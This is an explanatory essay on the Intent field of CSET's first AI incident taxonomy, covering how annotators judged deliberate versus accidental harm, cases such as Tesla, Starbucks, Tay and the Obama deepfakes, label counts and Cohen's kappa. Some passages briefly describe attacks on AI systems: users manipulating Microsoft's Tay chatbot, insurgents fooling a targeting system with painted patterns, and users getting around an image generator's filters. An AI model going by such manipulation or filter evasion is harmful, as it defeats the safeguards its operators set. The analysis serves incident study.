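# Deliberate versus accidental harm in CSET's AI incident taxonomy

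## What is the Intent field, and why was it created?

The Intent field is part of a scheme for classifying reported AI harms. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published the scheme in July 2021 for use with the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of events in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm. The scheme is now called CSETv0 because CSET later published a second one. For each incident, an annotator read the reports and filled in the scheme's fields, recording intent as "Deliberate or expected", "Accident" or "Unclear".

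People who write about AI risk often divide it into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm against its developer's intentions, and accident, where a system does harm that nobody in charge of it foresaw. The two need different remedies, and sorting real cases between them would be a first step toward learning how common each is. Whether the Intent field can do that depends largely on why CSET created it and what kind of database it was added to.

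### The AI Incident Database

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology companies and other organisations, opened the AI Incident Database (AIID) to the public in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it, according to the database's *About* page. Sean McGregor, the machine learning researcher who started the project, explained the reason for it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). Aviation and other mature industries record their failures and use them to improve safety, while companies that build AI systems have no such shared record and so repeat one another's mistakes. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which announced the database, gave three examples: a trading algorithm that caused a market "flash crash" in 2010, an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a facial recognition system that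 led to an innocent person's arrest in 2019. The announcement presented all three as failures of technology and included no case of someone using AI as a weapon.

The basic unit of the database is the incident, which has a number, a title and a short description. Editors attach reports to it, such as news articles, court filings, regulators' notices and other public documents. Reports on the same event share one incident number. If a local paper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors add the regulator's notice to the existing incident instead of creating a new one.

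When CSET began its work, the criteria for what counted as an incident were still growing case by case. Zachary Arnold, then a research fellow at CSET, contributed to the first version. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed defining an incident as an alleged harm or near harm event "where an AI system is implicated". The current editors' manual keeps that definition and adds that the harm may be to people, property or the environment.

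This definition depends mainly on three terms, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain for editors in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. "Alleged" means that the database records what public sources claim, without determining whether each claim is true. "Near harm" covers events that could readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not intervened. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects its own odd movement and shuts itself down usually does not, because its safeguard worked. "Implicated" refers to a but-for test, which excludes an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only cause or even the main one, and calling it implicated does not mean that an editor has found a defect in it.

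The definition does not depend on anyone's intent, so a swindler's fake video and a car's failure to stop at a stop sign can both qualify.

McGregor, Paeth and Lam wrote in 2022 that most incident reports came from the popular press, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a later study of the database, found that its material came mainly from news and trade media. This matters more for the Intent field than for most others. Journalists normally report what a machine did and who was harmed, but they may not report what the company running it expected it to do, which often only the company knows.

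The AIID also leaves classification to others. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, the post that launched CSET's scheme, McGregor (2021) wrote that the database "does not offer one canonical source of truth" about incidents, since reasonable people can have good grounds for classifying the same event differently. The database therefore hosts several taxonomies, which are structured sets of labels that outside groups apply to the incidents. Each group is responsible for its own. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* now shows three: CSET's second scheme; Goals, Methods, and Failures, which concentrates on technical causes; and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has its own intent attribute with the values intentional, unintentional and other. An "Accident" label on an incident page is therefore the judgement of whoever supplied it, not a finding by the AIID.

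### The taxonomy of July 2021

CSETv0 was the database's first complete taxonomy. McGregor announced it on 8 July 2021 and credited the taxonomy and the software that displayed it to Arnold, Helen Toner (CSET's director of strategy), himself, Alex Friedland and Alexandru Muscă. He said a "revolving group of Georgetown students" did the labelling. Because the credit is joint, it is unclear who drafted the definition of any particular field, though McGregor directed comments on the taxonomy to Toner. The published labels cover about 100 incidents.

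The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page sets out a broad scheme. Many of its fields describe the harm: its type (such as physical, psychological, financial or political), its severity on a scale from negligible to critical, whether it happened or was a near miss, whether anyone died, what it cost, and whether it fell more heavily on people of a certain race, sex, age or religion. Other fields describe the system. Annotators noted whether it was meant to perceive its surroundings, make decisions or carry them out, how far it worked without a human, what hardware it ran on, and whether its users were experts or members of the public. There are also fields for the economic sector, the place, the dates and the laws that might apply, and a few for plain-language descriptions.

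Two easily confused fields identify the organisations behind the system. The developer is whoever created the system, and the responsible party is whoever had operational control over it or over the people who did. These are often the same company, but a police force that buys a face-matching program from a vendor would be the responsible party without being the developer. The Intent field depends on responsibility because its definition refers to what the people or entities responsible for the system expected.

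The field is titled "Probable level of intent" on the database's page. It offers three labels rather than a scale, despite the word "level". "Deliberate or expected" applies when the system acted more or less as at least one responsible party expected. "Accident" applies when the harm arose from the system acting unexpectedly. "Unclear" applies when the evidence is contradictory or too thin to support either of the other labels.

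CSETv0's "Accident" label doesn't depend on severity, so a trivial mistranslation can be an "Accident" as readily as a fatal crash. This may confuse readers from aviation, where the word does indicate severity. The AI Incident Database's page *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that in aviation, an accident is an event with substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is one that substantially raised the risk of an accident. For example, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if the crew are burned while putting it out.

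### Why CSET wanted to know

In the same month, CSET published a policy brief by Arnold and Toner, two of the five people McGregor credited with the taxonomy. McGregor's post describes the taxonomy as the basis for the brief, which he calls CSET's primer on AI accidents, so the brief is the best guide to what Arnold and Toner wanted from the data.

In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) start by observing that machine learning systems are both powerful and fragile. These systems fail in ways that are hard to predict, and it is often hard to understand why they act as they do. Companies, governments and armies will deploy them anyway, because the benefits are large and competitors are adopting them too. As the systems spread from newsfeeds and advertising into power grids, hospitals and weapons, the same kinds of failure will do more harm.

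Arnold and Toner give deliberate harm one short paragraph in their brief. They mention attacks with swarms of drones and authoritarian governments that already use algorithms to discriminate by race or ideology, and they grant that "these risks are real, and they deserve attention". Most of the brief is about "unintended, accidental AI disasters". They cite the AIID for their first evidence that such accidents already happen, which ranges from false arrests to unexpected discrimination by software.

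They sort the failures into three types, a framework they credit to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at the AI company DeepMind. They illustrate each type with invented scenarios, most of them based on real events.

A failure of robustness occurs when abnormal or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. In one scenario, a fleet of driverless taxis receives an update that makes the cars brake for human faces near the windscreen. City buses are carrying advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour, and the taxis misidentify the printed face as a pedestrian. They stop short whenever a bus comes near, causing thousands of collisions. The scenario was partly inspired by incident 36 in the AIID, in which a Chinese recognition system misidentified a face in a bus advertisement as a real person.

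A failure of specification is subtler, since the system may do exactly what its instructions say, but the instructions capture only part of what people wanted. During a wildfire, navigation apps send drivers down certain side roads because they have no traffic. The roads are empty because the neighbourhood has been evacuated, and the routing algorithm does not account for fire.

Assurance fails when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. Arnold and Toner imagine software that distributes ambulances among New York's hospitals. One New Year's Day, it starts sending nearly all of them to a handful of hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the system's strange decisions have always turned out to be right before.

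CSETv0 has a field for these three causes, called "Causative factors within AI system". It defines assurance almost word for word as the brief does. Its definition of robustness is slightly broader, covering features of the environment as well as unusual inputs. Specification covers any behaviour that doesn't match the true intentions of the designer or operator. An incident can be assigned more than one cause. A researcher could use this field to count how often each of the brief's failure types occurred in real events.

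That researcher could not tell from the causes alone which events were accidents, however. All three describe a system going wrong in some respect, and much deliberate harm involves no failure. In the current manual, Atherton and McGregor give the example of someone using a deepfake, a synthetic video or recording of a real person, in a scam. This can be misuse even if the tool that made the deepfake worked as designed. They tell editors to include documented harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced". Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the term "AI accidents", which they trace to Arnold and Toner, nominally excludes purposeful harms. The database therefore covered more than CSET wanted to study, and CSET needed a way to identify the relevant incidents.

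This explanation of the Intent field is an inference, though a fairly safe one. McGregor's launch post gives no reason for the field, and Arnold and Toner do not discuss it in the brief. But the taxonomy's wording supports it. The definition of the field for human lives lost refers to people who died "as a result of the accident", and the one for public-sector use refers to systems "involved in the accident", although both fields apply to every incident, including deliberate ones. Whoever wrote those definitions seems to have thought of accidents as the normal case.

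The collection may have leaned the same way in its early years. McGregor, Paeth and Lam describe at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints in Palestinian areas, which the editors had not yet accepted as an incident in 2022. The editors were waiting for a known case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian. The three acknowledge that one could argue the system harmed people's privacy and their right to equal treatment simply by operating as its owners wished. Under the practice they describe, a known error would have been enough for the editors to accept the incident, but harm from a working system was open to dispute. This is a single case, but it concerns the kind of event that "Deliberate or expected" is meant to identify.

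Arnold and Toner's notion of an accident includes some harm that was deliberately caused. In one of their examples of robustness failure, insurgents steal the source code of an American targeting system, work out which painted patterns it classifies as hostile, and paint them on school buses. Air Force analysts, relying on the system's alerts, order strikes that kill 140 children. The insurgents intended this, but the story appears in a brief about accidents because the system failed its operators. On this view, an event is an accident if it surprises the people in charge of the machine. The Intent field, which refers to what responsible parties expected, rests on the same idea rather than the ordinary one of harm that nobody intended.

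CSET followed CSETv0 with a second taxonomy, CSETv1, based on its 2023 AI Harm Framework. According to the README in its repository (CSET, 2023), CSET developed CSETv1 and applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024. It has since stopped annotating incidents.

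## How does an annotator choose between the three labels?

An annotator filling in the Intent field compares what a system did with what the people running it expected it to do, whether or not they expected the harm. Suppose a lender tells its software to reject applicants from certain postcodes, and the rejections fall mostly on one ethnic group. The software did what the lender expected, even if nobody there foresaw the discrimination.

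### The wording of the definition

Annotators choose "Deliberate or expected" if the behaviour matched the expectations of "at least one of the people or entities responsible for it", according to the definition on the AI Incident Database's CSETv0 page. They can list up to three responsible parties for an incident. Suppose a city and a contractor jointly run traffic cameras that start fining ambulances. If the contractor knew the cameras would do this and the city did not, the contractor's knowledge is enough for the label to apply. A developer with no operational control doesn't count as a responsible party, however well it understood the system.

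"Accident" applies if the harm "arose from the system acting in an unexpected way", so it is not the exact opposite of "deliberate or expected". The annotator has to judge both whether the behaviour was unexpected and whether it caused the harm. The definition leaves open who must have found the behaviour unexpected, so both labels could fit the ambulance fines, which the contractor expected and the city did not. "Deliberate or expected" is probably the right label, since the words "at least one" would otherwise have little effect.

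The two labels other than "Unclear" require their conditions to be "established or highly likely". CSET gives no percentage, but this is evidently a higher standard than more likely than not. An annotator who thinks a malfunction is only slightly more likely than the alternative should therefore choose "Unclear". Since the database does not verify the claims in its reports, annotators can be only as sure as the reporting allows.

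The definition does not set out an order of steps, but its wording supports this one:

1. Identify the harm or near harm, and what the system did that led to it.
2. List the parties that had operational control over the system, or control over those who did.
3. Work out from the reports how each of those parties expected the system to behave.
4. If it is established or highly likely that the system behaved more or less as at least one of them expected, choose "Deliberate or expected".
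5. If not, ask whether it is established or highly likely that the harm arose from unexpected behaviour. If so, choose "Accident".
6. In all other cases, choose "Unclear".

The pages for individual incidents show a shorter question: "Was the incident an accident, intentional, or is the intent unclear?" Unlike the full definition, this question concerns the incident instead of the system's behaviour, mentions neither responsible parties nor a standard of evidence, and replaces "expected" with "intentional". Someone answering it about the lender would probably say that the discrimination was not intentional, though the label should be "Deliberate or expected" under the full definition. It is not clear which wording the annotators saw.

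### Intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal lawyers commonly distinguish four states of mind in a person who causes harm. Someone who intends a harm acts in order to cause it. Someone who acts with knowledge does not want the harm but is practically certain it will happen. A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and takes it without good reason, and a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed.

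*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a later CSET brief, similarly treats intentionality in AI incidents as a spectrum, from unforeseeable consequences to obviously intended harm. Many incidents fall in between, because developers or deployers neglected to consider a system's effects or recklessly disregarded harm that was easy to foresee.

CSETv0 has no labels for these intermediate cases, and its rule does not divide the spectrum at any single point. For example, a warehouse manager might set the speed of a mobile robot that then injures a worker. The table applies the published definition to two versions of this event. The resulting labels are an interpretation of the definition, and CSET did not assign them.

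| Manager's state of mind | The robot works as set, and its speed causes the injury | The robot's sensor fails, and the failure causes the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Intention: wants to injure someone | Deliberate or expected | Accident, unless the manager was counting on the failure |
| Knowledge: is practically certain that someone will be hurt | Deliberate or expected | Deliberate or expected, if the manager foresaw this failure |
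| Recklessness: knows of a serious risk and takes it | Deliberate or expected | Probably Accident, since the manager expected the sensor to work |
| Negligence: overlooks a risk that a careful manager would notice | Deliberate or expected | Accident |

When the robot works as set, the incident gets the same label whether the manager wanted to hurt someone or never thought about safety. If the sensor fails, an annotator can label the incident an "Accident" even if the manager was malicious. Hoffmann notes that systems designed for harm can also fail and do harm that nobody intended.

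The rule also depends on what the responsible parties actually expected, not on what a careful developer would have foreseen. Carelessness can therefore make "Accident" more likely, because a company that barely tests its product will be surprised by it more often than one that tests thoroughly.

Harm from a known error rate is harder to classify. A police force may know that its face-matching software returns a false match once in a thousand searches. It expects some errors, but not the particular one that leads to an innocent person's arrest. The phrase "more or less as expected" could cover that arrest or exclude it, depending on whether the annotator considers the software's overall record or the single search.

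### Tesla, Starbucks and Tay

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 30* concerns the robots in Tesla's factories. Tesla was missing its target of 2,500 Model 3 cars a week by about 500. It borrowed employees from Panasonic, which shared one of its factories, to help assemble batteries by hand. The incident's CSETv0 label is "Accident".

There is a good argument for that label. Tesla ran the robots, expected them to speed up production and was disappointed. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had removed a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" that did not work. The database names Tesla as the developer, deployer and injured party, so there is no other company that might have expected something different.

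The cause of the harm makes the label hard to choose. A CSETv1 note on the same page attributes the delay and the financial loss to managers who misallocated resources, and it rules out a link to the robots' performance. If that is right, the harm did not arise from a system acting unexpectedly, and "Accident" does not strictly apply. Musk partly supported this view when he called excessive automation "my mistake". Robots can work exactly as specified and still fall short of a manager's expectations if the manager planned the factory badly. The "Accident" label is easier to defend if "the system" includes the conveyor belts than if it means the robots alone.

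*Incident 10* in the AI Incident Database concerns Kronos scheduling software that apparently did its job. Starbucks managers used it to schedule shifts that allegedly left employees with unstable hours and incomes. In 2014 the *New York Times* described a 22-year-old barista and single mother in San Diego who had to scramble to plan a single month. An Atlanta barista later said that a manager blamed the software for her erratic hours. CSETv0 labels the intent "Unclear".

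The full definition seems to support "Deliberate or expected" instead. The program produced staff schedules as intended, and the complaints were about how those schedules affected people's lives, not about a malfunction. Starbucks had operational control and very likely knew what kind of shifts its managers were assigning. Whether it foresaw the hardship is irrelevant under the rule.

An annotator could still defend "Unclear". The reports focus on the workers and may not be enough to make it highly likely that Starbucks or Kronos expected schedules this erratic. But "Unclear" is a more natural answer to the short question on the incident page, because few people would say either that Starbucks set out to harm its baristas or that a working scheduling system was an accident. The page also has a machine-generated label of "Intentional" from the MIT taxonomy, which depends on whether the outcome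 was "expected or unexpected" in pursuit of a goal. That label is weak evidence about the facts, but it shows how much the answer can depend on the question.

*Incident 6* in the AI Incident Database covers Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours because it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. The incident's page shows several CSETv0 fields but no value for Intent, so the reader has to work out the label from the rule.

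In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Peter Lee of Microsoft said the company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before the launch. Then "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Lee said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this one. If Microsoft is the only responsible party, the label should be "Accident", because Tay did not behave as Microsoft expected. The annotators recorded all three types of failure (specification, robustness and assurance) as causes, which is consistent with that label.

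Some observers thought Microsoft should have foreseen Tay's failure. An expert in a 2016 *Wired* article, also in the AI Incident Database, pointed out that Microsoft had chosen all the features behind it. Tay learned from current conversations because Microsoft wanted it to discuss the weather and the news, which would have been difficult with a fixed store of data. The charge of negligence is reasonable, but it would not change the CSETv0 label, because Microsoft did not expect the messages that its learning method produced.

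The people who manipulated Tay, however, got what they wanted. The MIT taxonomy's machine-generated labels for the incident differ between two versions of the same page. The English page lists the main cause as "AI" and the intent as "Unintentional", while the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 6*, the Japanese version, lists "Human" and "Intentional". The English labels make sense if one considers only Microsoft, and the Japanese labels make sense if one considers only the manipulators.

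### Can an attacker or a user be a responsible party?

Operational control, which makes someone a responsible party, most naturally means the power to run a system, change its settings or shut it down. Tay's manipulators could influence what it wrote, but only Microsoft could withdraw it. The definition also covers anyone with control over the operators, such as an employer. On this reading, outsiders who feed a system misleading inputs are not responsible parties, so their expectations do not count.

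The same reasoning applies to the school bus scenario in Arnold and Toner's brief. The insurgents planned the strikes and painted "non-enemy" patterns on their own vehicles so that their leader's convoy could escape. But the Air Force ran the targeting system. The stolen code helped the insurgents predict how the system would respond, without giving them control of the Air Force's copy. The killings are therefore an "Accident" under the CSETv0 rule, as they are in the brief.

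If the insurgents had instead broken into the system and operated it themselves, the label would change to "Deliberate or expected", because they would have had operational control and the system would have acted as they expected. Their purpose and the number of deaths could still be the same. The distinction between tricking a system and taking it over is useful for studying how systems fail, but poorly suited to counting malicious acts.

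CSET's later work classifies harm differently. Hoffmann classes attacks on AI systems as intentional harm, which would most likely include the strike on the buses. McGregor's slide presentation *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) separates security incidents, in which the AI system is the target, from both intentional misuse and unintentional accidents. McGregor uses Tay as an example of a security incident. Classifying Tay this way avoids choosing between Microsoft's expectations and those of its attackers.

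The label can also differ between ordinary users who have the same purpose. Someone who runs an image generator on their own computer has operational control over it. If they use it to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the program does what they expected and the label is "Deliberate or expected". On a company's website, the company has operational control and the user only types requests. If the service makes such pictures for anyone who asks, it is still behaving as a responsible party expected. But if the company has installed filters and the user gets around them, the company did not expect the picture, and a literal reading would require the label "Accident". McGregor's slides classify the last case as a security incident because the hosted model was not supposed to fulfil the request.

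Annotators could avoid some of these results by counting users as responsible parties, since CSET does not define "operational control" further. The most frequent entries in that field are all companies, led by Google with 19 incidents, Amazon with 7 and Tesla with 5. This suggests that annotators usually named the organisation behind a system, though the counts do not show how they treated users in the less common cases.

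### Is expectation easier to judge than motive?

The best argument for the rule is that outsiders can judge behaviour more easily than motive. Reporters can describe what a machine did, and advertisements, manuals and public statements often indicate what it was supposed to do. An annotator can compare the two without accusing a company of wanting to hurt people. Motive is much harder to discover. Hoffmann writes that judging borderline cases with certainty would require knowing how developers and deployers made their decisions, and that this information is generally not available.

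But an expectation is also a state of mind. Advertisements describe the behaviour a company hoped for and rarely mention the failures its engineers predicted. After an incident, the best evidence that a company was surprised often comes from the company itself, which has a reason to say so. Lee's account of Tay, for example, may be accurate, but it comes from Microsoft. The rule works best when a machine plainly malfunctions, as when a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, and is much less reliable when a system works and the dispute is about how much its owner knew.

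In those cases the "Unclear" label is useful because it lets a CSETv0 annotator leave the question of intent open, so a lack of information about a company's decisions does not automatically count in the company's favour. Hoffmann, by contrast, had only two categories for intent, and assumed that borderline harm was unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary.

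## What did the annotators record, and how far did they agree?

CSET's annotators labelled 72 incidents "Accident", 24 "Unclear" and 4 "Deliberate or expected", according to the AI Incident Database's CSETv0 page. Leaving out the unclear cases, about 5% (4 of 76) were deliberate or expected. If the annotators got those 76 labels right, the share of all 100 would be between 4%, if every unclear case was an accident, and 28%, if none was. Even at 28%, accidents would outnumber the rest by more than two to one.

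The unclear cases probably include a larger share of working systems, like the Starbucks scheduling software, than the decided cases do, because malfunctions are easier to recognise from press reports than a company's expectations. Splitting the unclear cases in the same proportions as the decided ones would add about one more deliberate or expected incident, which is probably too few.

Annotators were less sure about harm than about intent. They recorded 41 incidents as causing harm and 15 as near misses, and could not decide about the other 44. Since they labelled 72 of the 100 incidents "Accident", at least 16 of those must also be unclear as to harm. The definition of "Accident" mentions only harm from unexpected behaviour, so the annotators presumably took "harm" to include harm that nearly happened.

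### An incident labelled "Deliberate or expected"

The CSETv0 page counts four incidents under this label but does not name them. One is incident 39, which a test copy of the AI Incident Database labels "Deliberate or expected". The incident concerns fake videos of Barack Obama. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington trained a neural network on 14 hours of Obama's recorded addresses to produce video of his mouth moving in time with an audio clip. A year later, the comedian Jordan Peele imitated Obama's voice in his own fake video to warn the public how easy such fakes were to make.

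The label fits the published rule because the software did what the researchers and Peele wanted, but they were not trying to hurt Obama or deceive voters. The CSETv0 annotators recorded the incident as a near miss. A CSETv1 annotator wrote in a note on the AI Incident Database's Japanese page for the incident (*インシデント 39*) that the videos technically involved misinformation but did not cause harm.

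So at most three of the four labels can refer to someone using AI to do harm. The 5% figure is based on so few labels that removing incident 39 would cut the deliberate total by a quarter.

### Why the totals are not real-world rates

McGregor wrote in July 2021 that CSET had applied its taxonomy to every incident then in the database. The 100 labels therefore cover more or less all of an early collection, which was not a random sample of AI harm. If it had been, the 95% confidence interval for the share of deliberate or expected incidents would run from about 2% to 10%. That interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, and the larger problem is how incidents reached the database. *From Incidents to Insights* cautions that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics.

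Most of the material came from the press, so annotators could usually label an event only if a journalist had reported it. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, think the database probably gives too much weight to newsworthy harms. They also think it misses incidents that occur before a system's release, since developers rarely publish information about that stage.

The database was also limited to English in 2021, and English articles still made up more than 99% of its reports in March 2023. A government could use AI against its own citizens for years without adding to the "Deliberate or expected" total if no English-language outlet covered it.

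Many of the early reports came from people who worked at member organisations of the Partnership on AI. McGregor thought this was a major reason why Google, Facebook, Amazon, OpenAI, YouTube and Microsoft were among the companies with the most reports, although more than half of the incidents involved systems from much smaller organisations. People who work in technology may think of products that went wrong more readily than of scams or police surveillance. If so, their submissions would have raised the share of accidents, but this is a guess, because McGregor did not break the labels down by submitter.

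The labels also predate the spread of generative AI, since CSET published them more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to MIT's *Incident timeline*, systems that generate images, voices or video have since grown to account for about half of reported incidents, and the share that MIT's machine classification marks as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The 2021 totals could therefore be a poor guide to the present even if they were accurate at the time.

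Even with a complete collection, editors would have to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied partly on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. An editor could enter this as a single incident or as one incident per family. Incident 39 combines two videos that different people made a year apart. Each incident also adds one to the total for its label, regardless of severity. The annotators rated the harm in 46 of the 100 incidents as negligible and recorded deaths in eight.

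### How CSET checked the labels

According to the AI Incident Database's CSETv0 page, two CSET annotators independently classified each incident. Their peers then reviewed the annotations, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. Readers can report any remaining mistakes.

This passage probably does not describe the work done in 2021. The same text appears on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page. Its introduction on the CSETv0 page describes the taxonomy as the "second edition" of CSET's scheme, but CSETv0 was the first, as Hoffmann and Frase confirm in a footnote. Someone most likely copied the newer text onto the older page.

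The AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* provides some separate evidence about the first edition. It mentions "several stages of classification review and audit", intended to keep the annotators consistent. The post is undated but probably dates from around July 2021, because it gives the same numbers of authors and publications (1,199 and 547) as McGregor's launch post.

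CSET very probably did review the Georgetown students' labels, and more than once. It is less certain whether two students labelled each incident independently. Agreement can be measured properly only between people who have not seen each other's answers, because a reviewer who starts from someone else's label may accept it in a borderline case where they would otherwise have chosen a different one.

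### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Neither the AI Incident Database's CSETv0 page nor Paeth and colleagues give a figure for how often annotators agreed about intent. Each incident had two independent labels, so the simplest measure would be raw agreement, the percentage of incidents where the two labels matched. Raw agreement can be high just because one label is very common. Someone who labelled every incident "Accident" without reading any reports would match 72% of the published labels.

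Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of inter-annotator agreement, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when two annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

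Suppose two annotators assigned labels at random, but each used the three labels in the published proportions. The chance of both choosing "Accident" for an incident would be 0.72 × 0.72, or about 52%. The chance of both choosing "Unclear" would be 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%, and for "Deliberate or expected" it would be 0.04 × 0.04, or less than 1%. Chance agreement would therefore be about 58% in all. If real annotators agreed on 85% of the incidents, their kappa would be:

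κ = (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.64

These annotators would have achieved about 64% of the possible improvement over chance. That is respectable by the usual rules of thumb, though some researchers would want a higher figure before relying on the labels. The 85% is only an illustration, and the published proportions are an approximation because they come from the final labels, which may differ from the annotators' first choices.

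A kappa for the whole field would barely reflect agreement on the "Deliberate or expected" label, because four incidents have little effect on it. Kappa can be calculated for that label alone by considering only whether each annotator chose it. The table shows this kappa for two hypothetical annotators who each chose the label for four of the 100 incidents, depending on how many of those incidents were the same.

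| Incidents that both labelled "Deliberate or expected" | Raw agreement on whether the label applies | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 94% | 0.22 |
| 0 | 92% | −0.04 |

If two annotators never marked the same incident as deliberate, their raw agreement would still be 92%. Kappa would show this disagreement, but it changes by about a quarter of a point with each incident they both mark as deliberate, so one or two difficult cases could decide whether the label looked reliable. Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence of reliability, because two annotators who generally agreed on only three-quarters of such cases would still have almost a one in three chance of agreeing on all four.

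### What CSET learned from its second taxonomy

CSET designed CSETv1 partly to reduce variation between annotators. Paeth and colleagues, who include Heather Frase, a co-author of the framework behind CSETv1, write that CSET repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures. It also divided large judgements into smaller ones. For example, annotators answered eight questions about an incident's setting, including whether the system could affect physical objects, whether it had been sold to users, and whether the event was a test under controlled conditions. They then used the answers to judge whether harm could be expected in that setting.

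These questions reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. Paeth and colleagues think this is partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experiences to the same reports.

Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm, and that death was the easiest harm to identify consistently. In one of their examples, a Scottish football club's AI camera mistook a referee's bald head for the ball during a match in October 2020 and kept filming it. Some people might see this as a disappointment for viewers, while others might argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Hoffmann and Frase were discussing harm here, but annotators probably had similar trouble with CSETv0's Intent field, because what a company expected of its system is no easier to observe than a referee's distress.

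Training annotators cannot remove all the uncertainty, because some of it comes from the reports. Paeth and colleagues point out that facts about an incident may be unavailable to the public, or lost if nobody kept adequate logs or someone destroyed them. Even a law requiring companies to report incidents would leave gaps.

CSETv0 has no field for an annotator's reasons, so a reader who finds the intent marked "Unclear" cannot tell whether the reports contradicted one another or contained too little information. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy deals with this by having annotators mark their findings as known or potential and record their reasoning with the relevant passages from the reports.

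### CSETv1's question about intent

CSETv1 replaced the Intent field with the question "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" According to the definition on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, annotators had to judge whether the system's purpose was to do harm. If it was, they also recorded whether the reported harm was the expected one. Hoffmann and Frase list this among the supplementary details that do not affect whether CSET considers an event to be AI harm.

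Under this question, harm does not count as deliberate just because the system worked as expected. The lender whose postcode rule led to discrimination nobody foresaw would get a "no", although CSETv0's rule classes the case as "Deliberate or expected". The Obama videos would probably also get a "no".

The new question should be easier to answer consistently, since annotators can often recognise a system built to hurt people without knowing what its owner expected at the time of the incident. But it has its own ambiguity, because the question covers systems "developed or deployed" to do harm, while the definition refers only to design. If a swindler clones a victim's voice with an ordinary commercial tool, one annotator could answer "yes" because the swindler used it to do harm, and another "no" because its developer didn't build it for that purpose.

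The AI Incident Database has separate records for individual CSETv1 annotators, including Annotator-1 and Annotator-3 (*CSETv1_Annotator-3*). The pages for these two give the questions and definitions but not the answers, so they don't show how often the annotators disagreed about intent. The database's charts of CSETv1 results cover fields such as the sector and the system's autonomy, but not the intent question.

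With the answers themselves, a researcher could match the annotators' records by incident number and calculate a kappa for intent. The calculation could use more incidents than CSETv0 offers, since CSET annotated nearly 300 before it stopped. But if few of those incidents involved systems built or deployed to do harm, the "yes" answers would be almost as hard to assess as CSETv0's four "Deliberate or expected" labels.

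## Does the field separate misuse from accident?

The Intent field only partly separates misuse from accident. It sorts systems by whether they behaved as their operators expected, and misuse can fall into either group, depending on who runs the system. How much this matters depends on the reason for separating misuse from accident, and some people who work on AI risk think the distinction does more harm than good.

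### Different causes, different remedies

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described the division into misuse and accident as the field's prevailing approach. They defined misuse broadly, as unethical use of AI, and accident as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

The practical reason to separate misuse from accidents is that a remedy for one may not prevent the other. People who worry about misuse try to keep dangerous capabilities away from those who would abuse them, for example by reviewing research before publication. People who worry about accidents try to make systems more robust and easier to interpret. Limiting who can use a model, for instance, will not stop a car from misreading a junction.

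Companies also have different reasons to report accidents and attacks. In his 2026 slides, McGregor notes that companies need to catalogue their products' failures to improve those products, but that product liability makes such records politically difficult. Security is commercially simpler because companies already collaborate on it. If a reporting scheme treated malfunctions and attacks alike, companies would probably report a larger share of the attacks.

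### Negligence, competition and structural causes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the division between misuse and accident useful but too narrow, because it directs attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the system or the system fails. Their main example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

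This case fits the Intent field badly. The engineers knew the car would not make an emergency stop by itself, but they did not expect it to kill anyone, so the label depends on whether the annotator describes the behaviour as failing to brake or as hitting a pedestrian. Neither label records the pressure on the engineers. CSETv0's field for causes covers only those "within AI system", so the free-text description is the natural place to mention that pressure.

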